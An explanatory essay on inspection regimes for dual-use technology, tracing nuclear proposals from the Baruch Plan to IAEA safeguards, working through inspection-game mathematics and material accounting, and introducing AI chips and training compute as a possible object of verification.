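# Verification that deters: inspection regimes for dual-use technology and their application to AI computing

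## Why inspection took the place of international control

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments use it when they have promised one another to forgo the prohibited or dangerous uses of a dual-use technology, which also has permitted civilian uses. Nuclear energy is the longest-running case. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so most countries let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA's measures for checking this are called safeguards. Inspectors from other bodies do comparable work on chemical weapons, and AI governance researchers have proposed something similar for the chips and data centres behind advanced AI models.

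Control is stronger than verification because it means holding or managing a material or activity so that nobody is in a position to misuse it. An agency that controls plutonium keeps it in its own plants, under its own staff, while an agency that verifies leaves it with the national operator, measures it, and raises the alarm if some is missing. The verifying agency cannot stop a government from taking the material, but it can offer assurance, meaning other parties' confidence that the government is complying. It can also deter cheating, because a government tempted to cheat has to consider that it may be caught.

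International control was proposed first, in 1946, when the United States called for international ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Its drafters had considered inspection and concluded that it would fail.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department to draft a policy on atomic energy. The committee appointed a Board of Consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The two groups' work came out that March as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

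The consultants started from the fact that most of the steps from ore to reactor fuel are also steps from ore to bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage in every country and judge what the operator meant to do with the product at each one. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, sets out the rest of the case. Inspectors would need to be good enough scientists to recognise a new route to a weapon, and good scientists would not stay long in a police job. Large numbers of foreign inspectors would cause friction everywhere, and the consultants expected Americans to find them as obnoxious as anyone else would. The worst problem would be rivalry, because if every government ran its own nuclear programme, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to start secret work of its own.

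The consultants' remedy was an international authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. If only the authority could mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else would be a violation, whatever the ore was for. So would a plutonium-producing reactor run by anyone else. The consultants called such violations "red lights". Inspectors would look for the existence of a forbidden activity, which is much easier to establish than its purpose.

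The consultants would have left research reactors and some power reactors in national hands, under licence, running on "denatured" fuel, which is contaminated to make it hard to use in a weapon. They were too optimistic about this. Wu notes that denaturing was still undemonstrated in practice 25 years later, and that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, which would have made the raw material harder to monopolise.

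President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, to present the American position. In his speech to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the core of the scheme, which was ownership or managerial control of potentially dangerous activities, with licensing and inspection of the rest. He retreated to a looser "dominion" over mines after hearing objections from mining interests. He also added penalties for violations, which no great power would be able to veto in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

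Baruch also admitted that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and sooner if it had prepared in secret. So even the most ambitious scheme of control ever put to governments in this field ultimately relied on detection and response. International ownership would have made an attempt to build a bomb conspicuous rather than impossible, and other governments would still have had to act on what they saw. Wu writes that Acheson and his committee colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, described the plan primarily as a "warning device".

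### Why the plan collapsed

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of supervision. The veto would stay. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", since it would let an outside body interfere in a country's internal affairs. He objected almost as strongly to inspection, which he thought irreconcilable with sovereignty. Soviet negotiators eventually offered periodic inspection of declared plants, but the commission's majority thought they offered almost nothing on hidden ones.

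Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission backed a version of the American plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By May 1948 the commission had declared a deadlock. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

The record doesn't show that international control cannot work. The terms favoured the United States, which would have kept its monopoly through the transition while the Soviet Union gave up its own programme. American officials also badly misjudged how long they could insist on these terms. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets needed twenty years to build a bomb, while Conant and the science adviser Vannevar Bush had correctly estimated three or four. The Soviet papers in the University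 of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show Stalin and Molotov following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. A plan built on inspection would probably have failed too. Nobody tested whether an international owner could run the industry or answered the consultants' objections to inspection.

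### From secrecy to safeguards

In the meantime, the nuclear powers denied the technology to everyone else. Until the mid-1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain treated the transfer of nuclear materials or know-how as a crime. *IAEA Safeguards* (IAEA, 1983) explains that this policy ended because three countries had made bombs by the early 1950s and France looked likely to follow, so secrecy was clearly not going to hold. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to export nuclear plant and material under safeguards. A year later, at a UN conference, the four leading nuclear countries published most of what they knew. They held back only enrichment, the process that raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, but ten or more countries had mastered it by the early 1980s. The IAEA judged that embargoes had delayed the spread of the technology, would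 delay it less as the years went on, and might drive some governments to build plants that inspectors would never see.

Exports gave suppliers leverage that Baruch had lacked, because a government that wanted a reactor had to accept checks on it. Early American contracts gave the United States the right to examine designs, call for reports and send inspectors. Before this, international agreements had rested mostly on good faith. The IAEA, founded in 1957, began taking over these duties in the early 1960s. Its inspectors made their first visit under its own system in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. During that decade its governing board extended the rules from small reactors to large ones and then to fuel plants.

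The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended the arrangement to every member without nuclear weapons, each of which must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The five countries that had the bomb at the time (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) are under no such duty, though most had volunteered some civilian plants by 1983. In 1946, Baruch wanted to disarm one great power and restrain another. Safeguards were not meant to do either, and this more limited aim is part of the reason they succeeded.

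### What safeguards are for

The terms of NPT safeguards are set out in INFCIRC/153, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1970. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". It adds that the prospect of being caught early should discourage governments from trying. The IAEA had to put numbers on "timely" and "significant" before inspectors could use the paragraph.

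The words "for purposes unknown" free the IAEA from having to establish what became of diverted material, as the agency explained in its Bulletin. It is enough that plutonium has left peaceful use and the government cannot account for it. This partly answers the consultants of 1946, who had thought inspectors would fail over questions of intent. Their own plan would have treated the presence of an unauthorised plant as the signal, whereas safeguards rely on detecting that material is missing from the accounts, which works only if the material was recorded in the first place.

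In 1983 the IAEA named three purposes, each fitted to a different situation:

| What the government is doing | Purpose of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Complying | To assure other governments of it |
| Contemplating diversion or misuse | To deter it |
| Diverting or misusing | To detect it |

It treated assurance as the chief value of safeguards and deterrence as "a subsidiary purpose". The reasoning was that a government that has freely signed a treaty will normally keep it, so inspections will normally confirm compliance. The IAEA now nearly reverses this order. Its stated objective is to deter the spread of nuclear weapons through early detection, which in turn provides credible assurance. People inside the system have argued over the emphasis. An article in the IAEA's Bulletin records the complaint that the focus on detection and deterrence had drawn attention away from the basic commitment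 states make when they sign.

The newer order seems more convincing, since an inspection that would miss a real diversion gives other governments little reason for confidence. But assurance depends on what other governments believe about the inspections, while deterrence depends on what the would-be violator believes about the chance of discovery and what would follow. The 1983 booklet acknowledges that the IAEA cannot know either belief. It also sets a modest goal, which is to make the risk of detection high enough that a government determined to have a bomb would choose some path other than secret diversion, such as openly leaving the treaty after three months' notice.

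### Why governments stopped short of control

Inspection took the place of international control largely because nobody could make governments accept more. The IAEA cannot compel a government to sign a safeguards agreement or physically stop one from breaking it. Its inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to the staff. In 1983 they also had no right to search a country freely for undeclared sites, and the IAEA thought no state would then have allowed it. Governments unwilling to allow such searches were not going to hand over ownership of their plants. Later agreements widened inspectors' access somewhat.

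International control would have meant owning and running the plants, which would have required a budget as large as an industry's. Even inspection, a lighter task, was short of money. The safeguards budget grew from $1.2 million in 1970 to $31 million in 1982, yet in 1981 inspectors carried out only about 54% of the routine inspection effort specified in the agreements for individual plants.

Companies in countries without the bomb also feared that inspections would leak their industrial secrets to competitors in countries with it, which the treaty did not subject to inspection. The model agreement therefore obliges the IAEA to protect commercial information and to avoid hampering a plant's operation. An international owner could hardly have met these conditions, since it would have known everything about the plant.

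Measurement uncertainty, usually counted as a weakness of verification, was also a less obvious obstacle to international control. In the early 1980s, measurements of nuclear material moving through a plant as powder, liquid or gas were uncertain by around 1% of the total, which at a large plant can be more than a bomb's worth. An international owner would have had the same instruments as inspectors, so it could not have known where every kilogram was either.

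Still, the case for international control is serious. Safeguards allow a government to assemble, lawfully and under inspection, much of what a weapons programme needs. The IAEA conceded in 1983 that 20 to 30 countries might already be technically capable of making a nuclear explosive, and that a political change could lead a country to make one without much delay. Under international ownership, there would have been no national enrichment plant to convert to weapons use, and the first unauthorised mine would have raised the alarm, probably years earlier than under safeguards. Governments repeatedly considered smaller versions of the idea, such as jointly run reprocessing centres and an international store for plutonium, but none had been put into practice by 1983. If a government can get from its first breach to a weapon faster than others can react, even good inspectors don't help much,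 and international control is better if governments can agree to it.

### AI chips, data centres and training runs

Whether inspection could work for AI depends first on what physical things inspectors could examine. AI compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations those chips perform. An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers, and the American company Nvidia designs the best known. Developers of large models use thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings that supply power and cooling. Fast links between the chips let them share one job.

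A model is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. In a training run, chips process a huge body of text or other data, compare the model's output with what it should have been, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat. Training also includes later rounds of refinement, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the results. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. The same chips can do both training and inference, and many can also do ordinary scientific computing, which makes them dual-use, much as a reactor is.

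The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a speed; FLOP alone is a quantity.) For the most common kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to produce an output and four to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

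Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, and finishing the run in that time takes a little over 10,000 chips. With 1,000 chips it would take nearly three years. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed, but using a tenth as many would still take ten times as long.

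When a training run ends, the chips are free for the next job, and the developer has a file that it can copy to any other machine with enough storage.

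## Calculating how much detection is enough to deter

The IAEA aims to deter governments by the risk of early detection, but that aim does not specify how large the risk has to be. Mathematicians have worked on this question since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of arms control inspections. They use the inspection game, a two-player model in which an inspector with limited resources tries to make an inspectee keep to a rule. The inspectee, here a government, may gain by breaking the rule and would do so in whatever way is hardest to detect. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how the work moved around 1968 from a nuclear test ban to the NPT, where inspectors had to deal with measurement error as well as deliberate evasion.

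### The deterrence condition

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, measures every outcome against compliance, which counts as zero. A government that violates the agreement and escapes detection gains d. If inspectors detect the violation, the government loses b, which covers everything that follows from discovery, such as sanctions or a broken alliance. Call the detection probability P. This is the chance that inspectors find a violation of a stated size within a stated time. A violator can then expect

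(1 − P) × d − P × b

Compliance is the better choice when this is below zero, which happens when

P > d / (b + d)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of d to b, so an analyst doesn't have to put an absolute value on a bomb or a trade embargo. If the gain from an undetected violation is a quarter of the loss from a detected one, the threshold is a 20% chance of detection. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 90%.

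Few inspections would have even a 50% chance of finding a well-hidden violation, but a violator usually has to get past more than one. If each inspection independently has a 10% chance of finding the violation, the chance that ten inspections all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. In general, if each of n independent inspections has probability p of finding the violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

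| Gain from success ÷ loss if detected | Detection probability needed | Inspections needed at 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 90% | 22 |
| 99 | 99% | 44 |

Getting from 90% to 99% takes as many inspections as getting from nothing to 90%. The table's figures also depend heavily on the inspections being independent. If the violator uses a hiding place that the inspectors' method can't detect, all ten visits may miss it for the same reason, and the combined chance of detection could be little better than the original 10%. A second method that fails in different ways may then help more than many repeats of the first.

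### What false alarms do to the threshold

A false alarm is a signal of violation when the government has complied. Avenhaus adds one to the model by supposing that it occurs with probability α and costs the innocent government f, which is less than b. Compliance is no longer free, since it carries an expected cost of αf, and the condition becomes

P > (d + αf) / (b + d)

A government that might be falsely accused even if it complies has less to lose by violating. The effect is small for a single inspection. If d equals b, f is half of b, and α is 5%, the detection probability needed to deter rises from 50% to about 51%.

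The effect grows with repeated inspections, because false alarms add up as detections do. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that when the payoffs don't depend on the timing of an alarm, all that matters is the overall chance that every inspection misses a violation and the overall chance that at least one accuses an innocent party. Ten inspections with a 5% false-alarm rate each give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With the same payoffs as before, this raises the detection threshold to 60%. Ten inspections with a 10% chance of detection each only just clear it, at 65%.

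When inspectors cover many sites, false alarms weaken each alarm as evidence of a violation more than they affect the threshold. If inspectors visit 400 sites with a 5% false-alarm rate, they should expect about 20 false alarms in every round, even if every site is honest. If one site is in violation and inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, any given alarm has only about a 2% chance of being real. That can justify a second look but not a public accusation. If the second look is slow or politically awkward, officials will learn to dismiss alarms, and the real detection probability will be much lower than the calculated one.

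Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then they miss more violations. Suppose inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, the measurement error follows a bell curve, and a violator removes an amount equal to two standard deviations of that error. If honest error triggers the alarm 5% of the time, inspectors catch this violator about 64% of the time. If they tighten the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the 400 sites produce a false alarm only once every two or three rounds, but the chance of catching the violator falls to about 14%. That would deter only a government whose gain from cheating was less than a sixth of what it would lose if caught.

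Avenhaus resolves this by having the inspector accept the lowest false-alarm rate that still makes compliance the operator's better choice. In the bell-curve example, with d equal to b and f half of b, that rate is about 2.4%. With d nine times b, it is about 26%, so inspectors would have to accuse an honest operator in roughly one inspection out of four, which a government probably wouldn't tolerate for long.

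### Why some violation remains when inspectors cannot commit

So far the inspector has always inspected. Suppose instead that the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. The inspector loses *a* if it detects a violation, because the agreement has failed, and a larger amount, *c*, if a violation goes undetected. It loses *e* if it raises a false alarm.

If the inspector is sure that the government will comply, an inspection can only produce a false alarm, so the inspector does better to stay at home. The government can work this out, and violates. But if the government is going to violate, the inspector wants to inspect, and then the government wants to comply. The two go round in a circle. The only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, has both of them acting at random. In Avenhaus's solution the government violates with probability

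v = 1 / (1 + (c − a) × P / (e × α))

Suppose the chance of detecting a violation (P) is 50% and the chance of a false alarm (α) is 5%. If detecting a violation rather than missing it matters ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the government violates about 1% of the time. If the two matter equally, it violates about 9% of the time.

Neither b nor d appears in the formula. The violation rate settles at the level that leaves the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends on the inspector's stakes and not on the violator's. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued that changing the size of a criminal penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate, as Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) recount in *Inspection and crime prevention*. In an arms control example, if d equals b, an inspection detects a violation 80% of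 the time, and the small term for false alarms is ignored, the inspector inspects 62.5% of the time. If other governments quadruple the penalty, the inspection rate falls to 25%, and the inspected government violates as often as before.

This result depends on the inspector gaining nothing from the penalty. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own game, the inspector collects the fine, and a larger fine does reduce violations, because it makes inspecting more attractive at any given crime rate. The same holds in Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves fare-dodging. An international inspectorate collects no fines, so Tsebelis's argument fits it better than it fits a transport company. But a penalty could still affect the inspectorate indirectly, because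 inspectors may care more about finding a violation if they expect other governments to act on it. That would lower *a*, and so lower the violation rate too.

### Announcing the plan in advance

The remaining violation disappears if the inspector can commit to a plan and the government believes it. Under this approach, which game theorists call inspector leadership, the inspector announces the odds of an inspection before the government chooses whether to comply. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the commitment device as a "roulette wheel" that determines whether an inspection takes place, with odds that the inspectee can verify. The wheel prevents the inspector from skipping inspections once everyone expects compliance.

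Surprisingly, the inspector commits to the same odds as in the equilibrium without commitment. These odds make the government exactly indifferent between complying and violating, but it now complies where before it violated some of the time. We can assume it complies because the inspector could always raise the odds slightly and make compliance strictly better. In practice, a treaty should include a larger margin, since nobody knows the threshold that precisely.

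Commitment also makes penalties useful again. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold d / (b + d), so the inspector can announce fewer inspections and still deter. Tsebelis's point still holds in a weaker form, because the commitment prevents the violation and the heavier penalty only reduces the number of inspections needed.

Avenhaus and Okada note that various international safeguards systems already work on the leadership principle, because inspectors tell the inspected party their procedures beforehand. Budgets also help inspectors commit. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that governments agree on the number of IAEA inspections and fund them, so the agency doesn't have to decide each time whether a visit is worth the money. But the commitment deters less if funding falls short of the plan. If a plan would give a 60% chance of detection at full strength,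 carrying out only 54% of the planned effort, as the IAEA did in 1981, would give about 32%, assuming that detection falls in proportion to effort. That is enough to deter cheating when the gain from it is less than about half the loss from being caught, but not when the two are equal.

An inspector can announce the odds and still keep the dates secret. Avenhaus considers a plant that gets one surprise inspection during the year and a thorough one at the end. A violator's gain grows with the time before detection and reaches d after a full year. Without measurement errors, the surprise inspection finds any violation already under way. If the operator can see the inspection happen, it can start violating as soon as the inspectors leave, and the inspector can do no better than to come at mid-year. The violator then gets half a year whether it starts at the beginning of the year or right after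 the inspection, so deterrence requires b to be more than half of d. If the operator can't tell whether the inspection has taken place, as with some remote monitoring, and the inspector picks the moment at random, b needs to be only about 37% of d.

### Few inspections over many periods

A fixed quota of inspections is easier to exploit when operators can count how many have been used. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes this problem for a nuclear test ban. Seismometers would detect many tremors, any of which might be a secret nuclear explosion, but the treaty would allow only a limited number of on-site inspections a year. If the inspector uses them up early, the other side can test freely for the rest of the year, and if the inspector saves them until the end, the other side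 can test in the early months.

Von Stengel gives the solution in general form. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of inspections left, and b the penalty as a multiple of the gain from one successful violation. Define

s(n, m) = the sum, for i from 0 to m, of C(n, i) × bᵐ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), and then recalculate for the next one. If b is zero, so that discovery merely stops the violator, this comes to m/n, and every possible schedule is equally likely. With a real penalty the inspector holds some inspections back. For five inspections over ten periods, with a penalty equal to the gain, the formula gives 256/638, or about 40% in the first period. Simple proportion would give 50%.

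An inspector would rarely know whether a violation has already taken place in an uninspected period, but can use the plan anyway. Von Stengel proves that the best odds are the same in either case, provided that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward.

Even the best plan doesn't fully deter violations. In the example of five inspections in ten periods, a government that intends a single violation can expect about 20% of the full gain. Commitment has a limited effect because, under inspector leadership, the government complies as long as inspections remain and then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations it wants.

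The problem seems to be the fixed number of inspections. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension, that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency and use a public randomising device. Suppose the device gives a 50% chance of inspection in every period, regardless of earlier inspections. The inspector still makes five visits in ten periods on average, but the violator can no longer wait for them to run out. In any period, a violator is as likely to lose a given amount as to win it, so its expected gain is zero, and any probability slightly above 50% deters it. The drawback is an unpredictable workload. About one time in 18, the device would call for eight or more inspections in ten periods, and the inspectorate would need enough staff to carry them out and governments willing to accept them.

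Dresher's game also assumes that inspectors can catch a violation only in the period when it happens. This is a fair approximation for a brief event that leaves little evidence. But stolen plutonium stays missing, so a later inspection can still detect the theft, and what matters is how long the violator has had the plutonium by then.

### Dividing effort among states

An inspectorate with a fixed staff also has to choose whom to inspect. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) finds that the best choice depends on how detection improves with effort. If each extra day of inspection improves detection less than the day before, the inspector should spread the effort over the states. If each extra day improves it more, the inspector should pick one state at random and send everyone there.

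If each inspection has an independent 10% chance of finding a violation, each additional inspection in the same state adds less to the chance of detection. With 20 inspections and two similar states, ten in each give a 65% chance of detection in each state. Sending all 20 to one state chosen by lot gives an 88% chance there, but since each state is chosen half the time, each faces only a 44% chance. Some searches, however, are nearly useless until they are nearly complete. Suppose half the staff would find a violation 25% of the time and the full staff would always find it. Splitting the staff gives a 25% chance of detection in each state. Sending the full staff to one state chosen by coin toss gives each a 50% chance, which is enough to deter both governments if their gains from an undetected violation are slightly below their losses from being caught.

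States also differ in how much they stand to gain. Suppose each inspection has a 10% chance of detecting a violation. Deterring a state whose ratio of d to b is 0.25 takes three inspections, and deterring one whose ratio is 9 takes 22. Splitting those 25 inspections evenly gives a detection probability of about 73% in each state, which is far more than needed to deter the first but too little to deter the second. Avenhaus and Kilgour warn that fixing the distribution of inspections in advance can be seriously inefficient, and a rule of equal treatment is an example.

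Yet unequal treatment requires someone to state officially that one government has more reason to cheat than another. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a dispute over this at the IAEA. Choosing enough inspection effort to deter a single state amounts to choosing a detection probability, which is a technical matter. This no longer works for several states with different incentives, though IAEA administrators tried to do it anyway. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". He was right about the mathematics, but an inspectorate answers to the governments it inspects, and a uniform technical standard may be the only kind they would all sign, even if it wastes effort.

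### Unknown payoffs and misjudged risks

Nobody can look up d or b, and Avenhaus and Krieger concede that analysts can often estimate such payoffs only very roughly, or not at all. In many of these games, though, the best inspection plan doesn't depend on the payoffs, which determine only whether that plan is enough to deter. One of their examples has a single surprise inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter of the year, and a thorough check at the end of the year. The inspector should choose among the three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Whenever the violation begins, inspectors then find it, on average, at most five and a half months after it starts. This is the best the inspector can do against a government that is set on cheating, and it also deters any government that a single surprise inspection can deter.

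Whether a government values a weapon at half or at nine times what it would lose if discovered depends on its aims, which other governments may misread. In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Averch (1963) argued that it could be difficult to tell a Soviet Union seeking superiority from one seeking stable deterrence. He added that even a government seeking superiority might rationally sign some agreements with adequate inspection, if new weapons were about to make part of its existing force superfluous. Signing an agreement is therefore weak evidence of a low d.

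The P in the formula also has to be the probability that the would-be violator believes. If d equals b, a government that thinks the probability of detection is 60% will be deterred and one that thinks it is 40% will not, whatever the real figure. Kolokoltsov and colleagues drop the assumption that players calculate. In their model of a large population, people periodically look at how others are doing and switch to whatever seems to work better, so a few visible successes can encourage more violation even if the true odds of getting away with it are poor. There are far fewer governments than fare-dodgers, so each government has very few cases to learn from and could greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

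Munich's ticket inspections give some idea of how the theory works in practice. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus found that checks were about as frequent as his model recommended, but the model also predicted that fines would cover the cost. He suspected that the checks weren't random in practice, because habitual fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors and got away in time. The average detection probability was about right, but it was probably much lower for the people who most needed deterring.

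### When the prize is decisive

The detection probability needed to deter rises towards 100% as the gain grows, and no inspectorate reaches 100%. If the best achievable probability is 95%, inspections can deter a government only if its gain is less than 19 times its loss. The ratio could well be higher for a government that expects a weapon to secure its survival or give it a lasting lead over its rivals.

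The basic formula is also generous in assuming that discovery always leads to the loss b. Suppose that other governments respond effectively only with probability R, and that the violator otherwise keeps its prize. The condition is then

P > d / (R × (b + d))

If d equals b and R is 80%, the required detection probability rises from 50% to 62.5%. If R is 50%, it rises to 100%. If the gain is nine times the loss and R is 80%, the requirement is 112.5%, so even perfect inspectors would not deter that government. A decisive gain may also reduce R and b, since other countries will be more reluctant to punish a state that already has a nuclear weapon.

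Earlier inspections might fix this because they reduce d, but more inspections cannot. A government caught with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb has gained very little, and other governments still have time to act.

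## Choosing what must be detected and how soon

The IAEA asked an advisory group of technical experts to put numbers on the terms "timely detection" and "significant quantities" in the model safeguards agreement. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that the group considered the problem for several years and recommended four numbers in 1977: how much missing material should count as significant, how soon inspectors should notice the loss, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. The IAEA adopted these numbers as provisional guidelines for planning. It later acknowledged that they could not be deduced from physics alone and that choosing them also had to involve policy.

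### Amounts and deadlines

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% of that isotope. Both figures include an allowance for losses in manufacture. For low-enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235 because a government would have to process the material further before using it in a bomb. These amounts describe a first weapon. The IAEA noted in 1983 that a single significant quantity would have almost no military significance for a country that already had an arsenal.

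The deadline comes from the conversion time, the time a government would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. As a worst case, the IAEA assumes that the government has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The conversion time excludes transport and final assembly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time (2022) | Detection goal (2005) |
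|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In 1983 the IAEA wanted detection time to be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, by which it meant up to three times as long. It gave inspectors two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. By 2005 the goal was a month. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon, whereas the term previously meant the longest delay the IAEA would accept.

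In 1983, the IAEA aimed for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false alarm rate below 5%. It used the 5% figure only to calculate how many samples to take. Inspectors followed up anomalies before anyone accused a government, so the rate of false accusations was far lower.

### Keeping the books

Inspectors start from a declaration, the government's own formal account of its nuclear material. Each plant consists of one or more accounting areas, and the operator records everything that enters or leaves each area. At intervals, normally at least once a year, the operator also measures what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

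MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, its book inventory is 110 kg. If the operator then measures 109.4 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.6 kg.

When the material comes as separate items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed canisters, the MUF should be exactly zero, and anything else means a mistake or a theft. (AI chips are items in this sense.) Plants that handle powder, liquid or gas almost never get zero, because of measurement error.

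A government that wants to divert material from its own plant can keep accurate records and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. To catch this, inspectors test whether the material unaccounted for (MUF) is too large to be explained by measurement error. The government can instead falsify the records so that they balance, which works only as long as nobody measures the containers it has emptied. Inspectors therefore pick containers at random and measure them.

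### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds N containers with x kg of plutonium in each, and inspectors want to detect the loss of M kg. A thief who empties containers completely has to empty M/x of them. If inspectors check n containers at random, each emptied one escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and they all escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N) raised to the power M/x. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion that inspectors are prepared to accept, gives the IAEA's basic sampling formula:

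n = N × (1 − β^(x/M)), rounded up

Take 1,000 containers of 0.5 kg each and a goal of 8 kg. The thief has to empty 16 containers.

| Chance of detection | Containers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 43 |
| 90% | 135 |
| 95% | 171 |

The first 43 checks give an even chance of detection, and reaching 95% takes another 128. Whether the additional checks are worthwhile depends on whom the inspectors are trying to deter. By the deterrence condition, even 14 checks would be enough to deter a government that stood to gain less than a quarter of what it would lose.

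A larger stock also requires more checks, because 16 empty containers are harder to find among 5,000 than among 1,000. The 171 checks that gave a 95% chance of detection with 1,000 containers would give about 43% with 5,000. The IAEA has faced a similar problem. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, reports that the number of significant quantities under safeguards rose fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while inspection days stayed about the same. Inspectors also gained better equipment, so their chance of detection may have fallen much less than in this example.

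The formula assumes that a check never misses an emptied container. If a dummy fools the inspector one time in five, independently for each container, 171 checks give about a 90% chance of detection instead of 95%. A patient thief can do much better by taking 8 g from every container in the store. That also comes to 8 kg, and every container the inspector samples is now short, but only by 1.6%, which a quick radiation reading might not show. Inspectors therefore use several methods, usually fast checks for empty containers on many items and slower, more accurate measurements on a few.

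### Seals and cameras

Operators of a working plant cannot remeasure everything every week or two. They would have to stop production, clean out the equipment and convert the contents into a form they can measure accurately, which often takes longer than the 7–10 days in which a government could make weapon parts. The IAEA concluded in 1983 that a plant could manage at most four such stock-takings a year, and that most operators would resist more than one or two.

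Seals and cameras provide monitoring between inspections. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the inspector last closed it, though it doesn't lock the container. If the seal is intact, the inspector need not measure the contents again. The simpler seals carry a unique number and markings and work only once. Electronic seals monitor a loop of wire or optical fibre and log every opening and closing. Cameras monitor ponds of used fuel. In 1983 they used film, which inspectors collected every two or three months. Many now send data directly to the IAEA, if the government agrees.

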